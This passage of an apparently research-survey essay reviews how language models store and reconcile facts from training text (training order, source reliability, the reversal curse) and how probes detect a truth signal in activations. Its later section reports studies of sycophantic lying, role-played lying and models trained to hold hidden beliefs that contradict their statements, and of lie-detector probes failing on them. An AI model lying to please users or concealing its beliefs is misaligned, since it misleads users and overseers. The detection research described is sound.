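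Betz and Richardson then introduced a statement that contradicted something all of a society's authors had agreed on. When they included the statement in the self-training, the networks came to accept it fully and adjusted related credences partly as conditionalization requires, without becoming noticeably less coherent. The networks were at best "noisy Bayesian agents", and the same network could respond very differently to similar pieces of evidence. Networks trained on the new statement alone also accepted it, but became badly incoherent.

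### From artificial text to ordinary text

Betz and Richardson left open whether vote counting explains contradictions in models trained on natural language, but one of their examples suggests that it often doesn't. An older model, XLM-RoBERTa, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw. A discursive dilemma arises only when authors disagree, and hardly anyone disagrees about where these cities are. The same is true of Gemini's contradictory answers about the river and the salt flat. Vote counting is a more plausible explanation for contradictions on subjects where people hold opposing but coherent views. For example, most authors in the training text might favour lower taxes, most might favour higher spending, and most might oppose borrowing.

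Ordinary text also usually reveals something about its author, which gives a model a way to avoid the dilemma. Betz and Richardson read their networks' credences from single sentences, which gave no clue about the author. In the experiments by Ravfogel and colleagues, the opening pair indicated the kind of text, and the network adjusted its next prediction to match. A model that did this with opinions could imitate one consistent author throughout a conversation and a different one in the next, which is close to the idea that chatbots play roles. Its contradictions would appear mostly between conversations. Neither set of experiments tested whether models adjust their opinions to the author in this way.

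The self-training result is also hard to transfer to models that write English. Betz and Richardson kept the texts to which the network assigned the highest probability, whereas in post-training a program or a person usually judges which of a model's answers to reward. The conclusions a network writes are usually valid in a language with two relations and strict rules of inference, but a model's high-probability continuations in English can contain bad arguments, and training on them could make the model consistently wrong.

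Researchers could test the vote-counting explanation on an open model whose training text is public. They would count how often the text asserts each of several connected claims and use these counts to predict where the model should contradict itself. They would then check whether it contradicts itself more often there than on equally difficult questions where the text is consistent.

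## How the timing and wording of training text affect what a language model knows

When a claim appears in training and how the text words it can affect what a language model stores, but a count of how often the text asserts the claim omits both. To study these effects, researchers usually train models on facts about invented or renamed people, so that the models cannot answer from earlier training.

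### How a network comes to store facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the models' knowledge of each person with sentence templates they had not used for that person in training, so a model could not succeed by remembering a sentence word for word.

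Learning had three phases. The models first learned which values each attribute could take. After "James Frida Zhu is a native of", they would predict a place, but no more accurately than if they knew only how common each place was. Performance then stayed at that level for a long time before the models learned which place belonged to which person. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people. During the plateau, the models developed the attention patterns that carry information from a person's name to where the model predicts the attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

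The order of training therefore matters even for unrelated facts. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that the final model does not retain data from before the plateau ended. Training first on text about a small group of people, then on text about everyone, shortened the plateau and increased the models' total knowledge.

When the researchers fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the damage was probably in the small non-linear networks between the attention steps, where such models seem to store most facts.

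Ramsey and colleagues argued in 1990 (see the second section) that a person can gain one belief and keep the rest. These models could not learn new biographies without losing facts from the old ones, although the two sets did not contradict each other. The facts interfered with one another because they shared weights, not because of their content. The models were tiny, with 44 million weights in the default version (not counting the word vectors), and larger ones may be less fragile.

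### A trace of when the model learned something

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger found in *Fresh in Memory* (2025) that a model's activations can show roughly when it learned about a person. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced every name with a random string, so "When was Cleopatra born?" might become "When was sjdhf born?" They divided the people among six datasets and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, on one dataset after another, with five passes through each. The datasets differed only in which people they covered and where they came in the sequence.

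After the sixth stage, the researchers asked the model a kind of question that was not in the fine-tuning data, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded its activations at the last token. They averaged these over the people in each dataset and took the direction from the first dataset's average to the sixth's. All six averages fell along this direction in the order of training. Choosing the direction this way guarantees that the first and last averages are far apart, but not that the four between them are in order. The researchers computed the direction from two of four separate fine-tuning runs, and it ordered the datasets correctly in all four. A direction computed from only the fifth and sixth datasets also worked.

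The six averages form a straight line only from a suitable angle, and from another angle they form a slight curve. The plane that best fits them captures only about 1% of the variation in the activations.

Averages can line up even when individual cases overlap too much to tell apart, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues also trained linear probes. A probe could distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the sixth with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, even though its training data didn't include those people's activations. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially early ones. Probes scored about 85% on a larger Llama model with 8 billion weights, which the researchers fine-tuned using a method that needs fewer computing resources. Accuracy fell to 50% when the model had trained on all six datasets mixed together from the start, as expected if the signal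 comes from the order.

It is less clear what the direction encodes. Training the model again on one of the earlier datasets, as a seventh stage, moved that dataset's average to the "most recent" end, so the direction does not record when a person first appeared in training. Training on a dataset for 15 passes instead of five also moved its average further towards that end, so the amount of training matters as well as the timing. Recency alone cannot explain the order of the averages. After a seventh stage of 30 passes through all six datasets mixed together, every person was equally recent, but the averages kept their original order and a probe could still distinguish the first dataset from the sixth with about 63% accuracy.

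A probe that identifies which of two fine-tuning stages an example came from might only be detecting that the model knows more about people from the later stage, since later training damages earlier facts. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested several versions of this explanation. They measured six properties of each activation pattern, including its overall size, and seven properties of the model's output scores, including the confidence of the prediction. For each group of properties, they sorted the examples into bins by all the properties at once and discarded examples until every bin held equal numbers from the two stages. A probe trained on the remaining examples could not succeed by using size or confidence. For most of the last ten token positions, it did about as well as a probe trained on a random sample of the same size. Balancing the examples by the variety and confidence of longer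 continuations lowered accuracy by a few percentage points.

The control for loss is weaker. The researchers balanced the probabilities the model assigned to the earlier tokens of the question, and so the loss on those tokens. But the test questions came without answers, and the researchers do not list the loss on the correct answer among the properties they balanced. The probe could therefore still be detecting how well the model knows a person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the signal may be related to some form of confidence, because the direction that separates people who appeared in training from people who did not also puts the six datasets in order.

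A model can learn to report which training stage an alias came from. After further training on questions of the form "Which training stage is this alias from?", the two-stage model answered correctly for 79.8% of people not included in that extra training. This shows that the information is available to the model's own computations, but not that the model uses it in ordinary answers.

The trace is also tied more to the people described in the training text than to particular statements about them. When both stages covered the same people but contained different questions about them, probes identified which stage a given question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed even that signal. The trace is therefore too coarse to help the model much in doubting a particular statement, as a person might doubt a phone number they remember getting from an old address book, even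 if the model did use it.

### Which claim wins when training texts conflict

Information about timing would be most useful for facts that change. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 cases in which a post, such as head of government or head coach, passed from one person to another between 2010 and 2024. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Given an undated question about who holds the post, the models assigned the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53% to 54% of cases, close to an even split. In many of the cases, a model may have learned neither name well.

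They then kept only the cases where a model gave the later name a reasonably high probability in reply to a dated question. In 4% to 10% of these, depending on the model, there was a conflict, meaning that the model favoured the earlier name when the question had no date and the later name when it had one. When a short date was added to the front of the question, the models favoured the later name in 61% to 81% of these conflicts. The selection partly guarantees a high figure, since a case counted as a conflict only if the model had already favoured the later name in reply to a dated question.

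These conflicts can arise even when the model's representations are consistent. Much of the training text comes from the years when the earlier person held the post, and a text predictor has no fixed current date for interpreting "Who is the chairperson?" If a model gives the right name for each date, its record of the post could be consistent, and the only uncertainty could be which year the question refers to.

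In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about one attribute, either the university or the employer. For comparison, they trained copies of the models without the contradictory biographies. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 48 layers, they converted the activations at each layer into a provisional prediction. In both versions, these predictions grew steadily more certain from layer to layer until about layer 40. After that, they kept growing more certain in the copy trained without contradictions, but became less certain in the other as probability moved to competing answers.

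The contradiction therefore affected the prediction only near the end of the computation. Pham and colleagues found no single mechanism that settles such conflicts and suggest that separate circuits store the two claims. Replacing part of the activations at the best single layer with those from the consistent copy changed the answer in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. For conflicts made from real facts, the range was 14% to 43%. These results give no evidence that a model reconciles two claims when it learns the second.

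How often the training text mentions a subject also matters, but not in every model. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) measured how strongly 31 models favored a stored fact over a prompt that contradicted it. A typical prompt stated that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. Seventeen of the models gave the stored answer more often for countries that people write about more, as estimated from general text because the training data of many models is not public. Qwen3-32B, the largest model tested, showed no such relation. The researchers suggest that the model was trained on so much text, reportedly 36 trillion tokens, that even rarely mentioned countries came up often enough. Pythia, an older family that showed the effect in nearly every size, was trained on 300 billion.

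Post-training made some models give the stored answer more often and others less often. It lowered the rate of stored answers in the Qwen3 models by an average of 12.7 percentage points across six kinds of fact. In the Ministral-3 family, the instruction-tuned version gave the stored answer 20.9 points more often than the base version, while the reasoning version gave it 5 points less often. The wording of the question had a larger effect than post-training. In Qwen3-14B, switching from a plain question to a sentence that began "Of course, the capital of" changed the rate of stored answers by 95 points, according to the body of the paper, although its abstract gives a maximum of 80. Because a model may give the stored answer under one wording but not another, a single template cannot measure how strongly the model believes something.

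These prompts set a training text against a sentence in the conversation, so they give only indirect evidence of which of two conflicting training texts a model would follow. The evidence from Hossain and colleagues on frequency and recency is also indirect, because they only compared models that differed in other ways. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same dated text in chronological, reversed and shuffled order, and then ask each copy about facts that had changed.

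### Learning which sources to rely on

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Formality is Favored* that when training texts conflict, their style affects which facts a language model favours. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an older model with 7 billion weights, on ten biographies for each of 1,000 invented names. For each name, five biographies gave one set of facts in one style, and the other five gave a conflicting set in another style. The researchers then checked which version of each fact the model gave a higher probability in a short, plain sentence. The model favoured facts from newspaper-style texts over those from novel-style texts 64% of the time and over those from social media posts 61% of the time. It favoured facts from correctly spelled texts over those from poorly spelled ones 60% of the time. It still favoured the newspaper facts when the test sentences were written like a novel,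 so it was not just favouring facts whose training style matched the test.

To find out where such preferences come from, Li and colleagues labelled some training texts with the names of made-up newspapers. Two sets of these newspapers gave conflicting reports about the same people. For one group of people, additional texts mostly agreed with the first set and contradicted the second. For another group, the training text contained only the newspaper reports, with equally many on each side, but the model came to favour the first set for this group too. When the additional texts supported both sets equally, the model had almost no preference.

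Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) had already studied a stricter case in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and they call this kind implicit because nobody designed the training procedure to produce it. In the first stage, they trained the model on definitions such as "xyz Cleopatra", which linked a random alias to a famous person, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. The answers always fitted definitions with one tag, so "xyz" was a queen. They never fitted definitions with the other tag, so an alias defined as Socrates might be described as having lived in the United Kingdom.

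The second stage contained only new definitions. A third of them had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a tag the model had not seen before. When asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent across 20 runs. The model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so it had not simply ignored the unreliable ones, but it made more use of the reliable ones in its answers.

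In a variation on the first stage, each tag was misleading 5% of the time. The model relied more on false definitions with the usually reliable tag than on true definitions with the other tag, even though its training data included answers showing which definitions were true.

One possible explanation is that, after the first stage, the weights are at a point where a step that reduces the error on a reliably tagged definition also reduces the error on questions about the same alias. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the gradients for definitions and questions pointed in more similar directions when the definitions had the reliable tag. It is less likely that the model recalls the tag when it answers, because the researchers could not recover the tag from the activations with a linear probe. When they asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better on definitions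 with the unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one, and neither explanation accounts for this.

Of the evidence on training text, these experiments come closest to showing a connected body of belief, because what a model learned about some claims changed what it learned from others. (*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models also favor credible sources within a prompt.) The experiments imply that two models with different training histories can learn different things from the same document. But a model that learns more from one tag doesn't necessarily represent that tag as reliable, and the failed probe gives some reason to doubt that it does.

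### Facts that work in only one direction

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect of reliability only when a definition put the famous person's name after the alias. Definitions with the name first hardly helped the model say who the alias was. This fits a more general failure that *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated. Models of the time that learned "A is B" from training text often could not answer a question that gave B and asked for A.

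"The Reversal Curse" fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about fictitious celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'"). For others, the description always came first ("The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne"). A third set appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

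| Order in the training text | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one, so it had not learned the reversed fact even weakly. Using larger models or more data did not help. But models could easily reverse a fact that appeared in the prompt, so they were capable of making the inference.

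GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given a parent it had named and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son. This test is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training text.

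Next-token training may explain why a network that learns to predict B after A doesn't also learn to predict A after B. A simple example is a network that consists only of a table of scores, with a row for each token it might read and a column for each token it might predict next. There are three tokens, A, B and C, and every score starts at zero, so each prediction has a probability of one third. The network then trains on the text "A B". The gradient for each score in row A is that token's predicted probability, minus 1 if the token is the one that came next. With a learning rate of 1, the first training step raises B's score by 2/3 and lowers the other two by 1/3, which raises the probability of B after A to about 58%. Row B isn't used in this prediction, so its gradient is zero, and the probability of A after B stays at one third no matter how many times the network trains on "A B".

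Real networks share weights between predictions, so they could in principle connect the two directions of a fact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that a simplified network does not, under certain assumptions. If training includes only one direction, the network gives the right answer to the reversed question exactly the same score as the wrong answers, much as GPT-3 does.

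*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse using pairs of inverse relations, such as "is the parent of" and "is the child of", because not every sentence with "is" should be reversible. For example, a cat is a mammal, but a mammal need not be a cat.

Changing the training method can remove much of the failure. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model whose training included filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues also reported large improvements in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024). They kept next-token prediction but trained on each text both forwards and backwards, leaving names intact in the reversed version.

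Ordinary training still produces the failure in a newer model. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, in the usual way, and it scored close to 0% on reversed questions. They then preceded each full sentence with a copy that had some words hidden. When the hidden words were the name, the model had to predict the name just after reading the description, and accuracy on the fictitious celebrities rose to 45%. When the name was never hidden, accuracy fell to zero, so the model learned the reversed fact only when training required it to predict the name from the description.

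Even then, the two directions did not seem to share a representation. The activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear probe could not distinguish between the step from a fact to its reverse and the step from a fact to an unrelated one. Coda-Forno and colleagues think the model stored the two directions separately, though they measured the distances on only 20 facts and cannot rule out a more complicated link between them.

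This weakens one of Herrmann and Levinstein's proposed tests of coherence, which checks that a model treats "Paris is in France" and "France contains Paris" alike. A model could pass because it represents one fact that both sentences express, or because its training text included many examples of each. A model that reasons in writing could also pass by searching, for example by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's mother until it reached Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A stricter test would use further training to change the fact in one direction only, then check whether the model's answer in the other direction also changes.

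## The search for a truth signal inside language models

A model's answers can change with the wording of a question, but its activations may be steadier. If those activations contain a signal that separates true statements from false ones, a probe could read what the model represents as true even when its answer is wrong. Researchers have built many such probes since 2022, and most classify simple factual statements well. But they disagree about what the probes detect, because many other properties correlate with truth in any list of such statements.

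### Building a truth probe

Researchers first need statements they can confidently label true or false. In 2023, in one of the first experiments to look for a truth signal, Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 statements on six subjects, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). About half were true.

The next step is to run each statement through the model and record the last token's activations at one layer. Only the last token's activations can reflect the whole statement, because attention passes information only from earlier tokens to later ones. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose the layer where the gap between the true and false groups was largest relative to the spread within each group.

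The usual probe is logistic regression, a linear probe that converts its weighted total, *z*, into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). Totals of 0, 1 and 3 become probabilities of 0.5, 0.73 and 0.95. Training adjusts the probe's weights until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The trained weights define a truth direction, along which true and false statements separate. A simpler way to get a direction is to take the mean difference, which is the average of the activations for true statements minus the average for false ones.

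Finally, the researcher tests the probe on a subject it has not seen. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), using small neural networks as probes on LLaMA 30B, one of Meta's first open models. They trained the probes on all subjects but one and tested them on the one left out. At the last layer, accuracy was 72% for animals, 83% for scientific facts and 97% for an added set about capitals, which overlapped with the statements about cities.

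Most later studies report AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect separation gives 1, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Bao and colleagues used this measure to check whether the probes were creating the signal themselves. On statements about animals, four types of probe scored 1.0 with Llama-3.1-8B but between 0.50 and 0.58 with a copy of the model that had random weights, so the separation comes from training.

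### Coherence in place of labels

Researchers can only label statements whose truth is already known, and a probe is least useful for those. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find a truth signal without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

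CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The two texts differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so the method subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" texts from each "yes" text, and does the same for the "no" texts. It then trains a linear probe that gives the two texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. The loss for each pair is

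[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities sum to 1. The second penalises hedging, since a probe could otherwise output 0.5 for everything.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

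The bottom two rows have the same loss, so CCS can sort answers into two groups but cannot tell which group is true. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%. The probe's outputs are also not credences. Even if a model were 60% sure of something, training would push the probe towards 0.99, because outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 have a much higher loss than 0.99 and 0.01.

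Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers averaged 67.2% after a correction for bias towards one answer, and logistic regression trained on labelled examples reached 83.7%. When prompts to the model UnifiedQA began with questions that had wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS therefore looked like a way to recover correct answers from a model even when it gives false ones.

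Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss isn't specific to knowledge, because a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. Such a probe outputs 1 for the "yes" text and 0 for the "no" text when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two outputs always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

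The proof shows that such a probe is possible in principle, but a linear probe might not be able to compute the property from a real model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla. They asked the model to classify movie reviews as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In many of the 50 training runs, the probe had learned to identify the added word perfectly.

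In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character's opinion, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This result is a little harder to interpret than the banana result, because the prompt also described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies. Given that description, it would have been correct to predict that the next speaker would agree with her. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS made much the same predictions as a standard method that only finds the largest pattern of variation in the same pairs, so the coherence rule probably contributed little.

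Levinstein and Herrmann got worse results on plain statements and their negations. With LLaMA 30B, CCS achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without "not" and 0.035 for statements with it. The probe had learned to detect the word "not", which subtracting the averages was supposed to prevent.

### What goes wrong with "not"

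Probes trained with labels had trouble with negation too. Levinstein and Herrmann tested theirs on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". On scientific facts, their probes scored 81% to 83% on the original statements but 37% to 41% on the negations. Adding the original statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised the scores on the negations to only 53% to 60%.

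A probe that had learned nothing relevant would be right about half the time, so a score below 50% is informative. A probe can score below chance by detecting whether the things in a sentence belong together, regardless of what the sentence says about them.

| Statement | Do the places match? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Australia | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | yes | no |
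| Paris is not in Australia | no | yes |

In sentences without "not", a match always coincides with truth, so training on them cannot determine which of the two a probe learns to detect. In negated sentences, a match makes the sentence false and a mismatch makes it true.

Later work found that whether a probe generalizes to negated statements depends on which layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 of 32 onwards, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new statements of this form. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning that in nearly every pair of one true and one false statement, they scored the false one as more likely to be true.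 Probes from the middle layers did well on both forms.

Poulis and colleagues explain the change with two directions that Bürger and colleagues had identified in 2024. When a sentence contains "not", true and false swap sides along one direction but stay on the same sides along the other. At layer 7, the direction that swaps accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. By layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and after that the stable direction accounts for more. Bürger and colleagues had described the pair as the way models represent truth. If Poulis and colleagues are right, the pair reflects an intermediate stage of the model's computation.

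Depth can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes read the last layers of their model and still failed. Bao and colleagues attribute such failures to the models. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on negated statements about the same topics. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B and all six with its instruction-tuned version. This account fits the failure on LLaMA 30B, which is older than any of these models. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so the probes only had to beat chance. They also read Llama-3.1-8B at around layer 12, where the two directions are still level, so a later layer might have done better. Both explanations could be right. Stronger models may separate truth from wording, but only partway through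 their layers.

### Statements that take some working out

A probe trained on single facts about cities also worked on pairs of facts joined by "and". It did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five names. Training on an easier counting task helped little. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on lists of two cities, it scored 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation also got steadily worse as the test problems added a second and third operation.

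This may be weaker evidence about truth directions than it seems. A model has to finish counting before its activations can reflect whether the count is right, and it may not have finished by the end of the sentence. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could answer these questions.

Another of their results suggests that models do not fully evaluate every sentence they read. Probes trained on sums with two operations transferred poorly to facts about cities when the model was given only the statements. When a request to judge correctness came before each statement, the same kind of probe scored 0.96 on the facts. Adding the request also made probes trained without it unreliable at some layers. A researcher who trains a probe on one prompt and uses it on another could mistake this unreliability for a change in what the model represents.

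### One truth direction or many

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a truth direction for one kind of statement works for others. They used five kinds:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
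- ethical, in which the model judged whether an action was wrong.

Llama-3.3-70B processed each statement as if it were its own reply to a user. A probe trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

The same probes barely beat chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, which Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, the model first answered a science or mathematics question. It then saw the question again from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. The model switched 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident in its first answer.

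A switch isn't necessarily a lie, because someone who hears a professor disagree may reasonably change their mind. The result held when Ying and colleagues kept only questions the model had first answered correctly, so every switch was to a false answer. Even then, the model may have kept representing the right answer in a form the probe could not read, or it may have stopped representing it as right.

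In the other kind, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted true statements as the lies, since the user had asked for falsehoods. A probe that detected only literal truth should have scored near 0, and one that detected what the user expected should have scored near 1. A score close to 0.5 means the probes did neither reliably.

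Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found that many of the eight published probes they tested also failed on role-play. The test used 8,916 answers from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held those beliefs. Probes that had worked on ordinary prompted lies did much worse on these models. A judge that read the reasoning did best, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that appeared in it.

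Ying and colleagues hypothesize that general truth directions exist alongside directions specific to one kind of truth. A probe trained on all their data did well on everything, including both kinds of lying. To find out how many such directions there were, they deleted the probe's direction from the recorded activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test involving insider trading. After removing the shared directions, they still found others that worked for one kind of truth but were close to chance on the rest.

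The general directions may be less unified than they look. Suppose one activation is +1 for true geographical statements, −1 for false ones and 0 for everything else, and another does the same for lies told to please a user. A probe that adds the two will separate true from false perfectly in both cases, even if the model never combines them. Ying and colleagues suggest a similar possibility. A general probe would still be useful for monitoring, but it would not be evidence that the model has a single representation of truth.

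They also show that a common argument against a shared direction is weak. Researchers often compare two probes by the angle between their directions, and take a right angle to mean that the probes detect different things. But most of the 8,192 dimensions in this model hardly vary, so differences between probes in those dimensions change the angle without affecting the results. The ordinary angle explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while a version that gave more weight to the dimensions that vary most explained 98%. The same criticism applies to Poulis and colleagues' finding that asking a model to judge correctness turns some truth directions almost at right angles, so their evidence about transfer is more convincing than their evidence about angles.

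### What post-training does to the signal

Developers often release a model both before and after post-training. Comparing the two versions is a direct way to see how post-training affects the truth signal, because the later version starts from the earlier one's weights. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then tested them on sycophantic lying. The probes had an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their respective chat versions.

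Post-training therefore seems to move the representation of sycophantic answers away from that of ordinary falsehoods. The same pattern appeared in two Qwen models, but only with a heavier penalty on large probe weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. But post-training that rewarded agreement could have changed both the behaviour and the activations without either causing the other. Post-training also has several stages, and the comparison can't show which of them caused the shift.

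Post-training does not cause a general loss of structure in the truth signal. The best layer for reading truth was the same before and after post-training, and the signal held up better in the later layers of chat models than in those of base models. In Bao and colleagues' negation test, the instruction-tuned 70B model did slightly better than its base version.

Models with quite different training histories can also develop corresponding truth signals. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. They fitted a linear conversion between each pair of models on neutral text, without any truth labels, and used it to transfer probes from one model to another. For truth and for positive or negative sentiment, the converted probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe.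 This fits the evidence in the third section that well-trained networks organise a subject in partly similar ways, and post-training seems to alter that organisation without replacing it.

### Whether the model uses the signal

Researchers test whether a model uses a truth direction by adding that direction to the model's activations, which is called steering. Nanda and colleagues used the same method on Othello-GPT. In *How Context Shapes Truth (2026)*, steering along the mean difference reversed nearly every "True" or "False" answer in all the models tested except Qwen. As the second section explained, steering a state that only controlled the choice between those two words would have the same effect.

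Ying and colleagues used a test without those words. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they compared the probabilities Llama-8B gave to the correct answer and to a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of the ratio of correct to wrong by an average of 0.05, which makes the ratio about 5% higher. Steering along the general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07. The specific directions made the wrong answer less likely, mostly on questions where the correct answer was already the more likely of the two, and did not turn wrong answers into right ones.

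The direction that detected truth across the most subjects did not make this model more truthful. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar gap between detecting truth and steering a model towards it within a single subject. They compared a range of directions, from a probe adjusted for the variation within each group to the plain mean difference. They scaled the push along each direction to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, then measured how far it moved the model towards true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The best truth probe was much better than the mean difference at detecting truth, but had only 21% to 64% of its effect on the model's answers.

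A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network has two activations. The first is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, plus an amount *n* that depends on sentence length. The second is just *n*. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which cancels *n* and leaves +1 or −1. But if length is unrelated to truth, the average true statement differs from the average false one only in the first activation. Moving the activations by 1 along the probe's direction raises the first by only 0.71 and lowers the second, which is unrelated to truth, by the same amount.

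A weak steering effect from a good probe is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores truth, since the researcher may have pushed in the wrong direction. A strong effect is ambiguous too, because answers that are nearly tied can change under almost any disturbance. Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards a state associated with not knowing the answer. The models then declined to answer many questions they had been getting wrong in varying ways, but few that they kept getting wrong in the same way. When a model had given the right answer in at least one of several attempts, steering sometimes made its main answer correct, but a random push of the same size did so about as often.

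Removing the truth signal would be a more demanding test than adding to it. If the model relies on the signal, its answers should get worse. Ying and colleagues erased truth directions from activations they had already recorded, then trained new probes on the edited activations. This showed which kinds of truth share directions, but not how the model would have answered without them.

### How the signal scores as a belief

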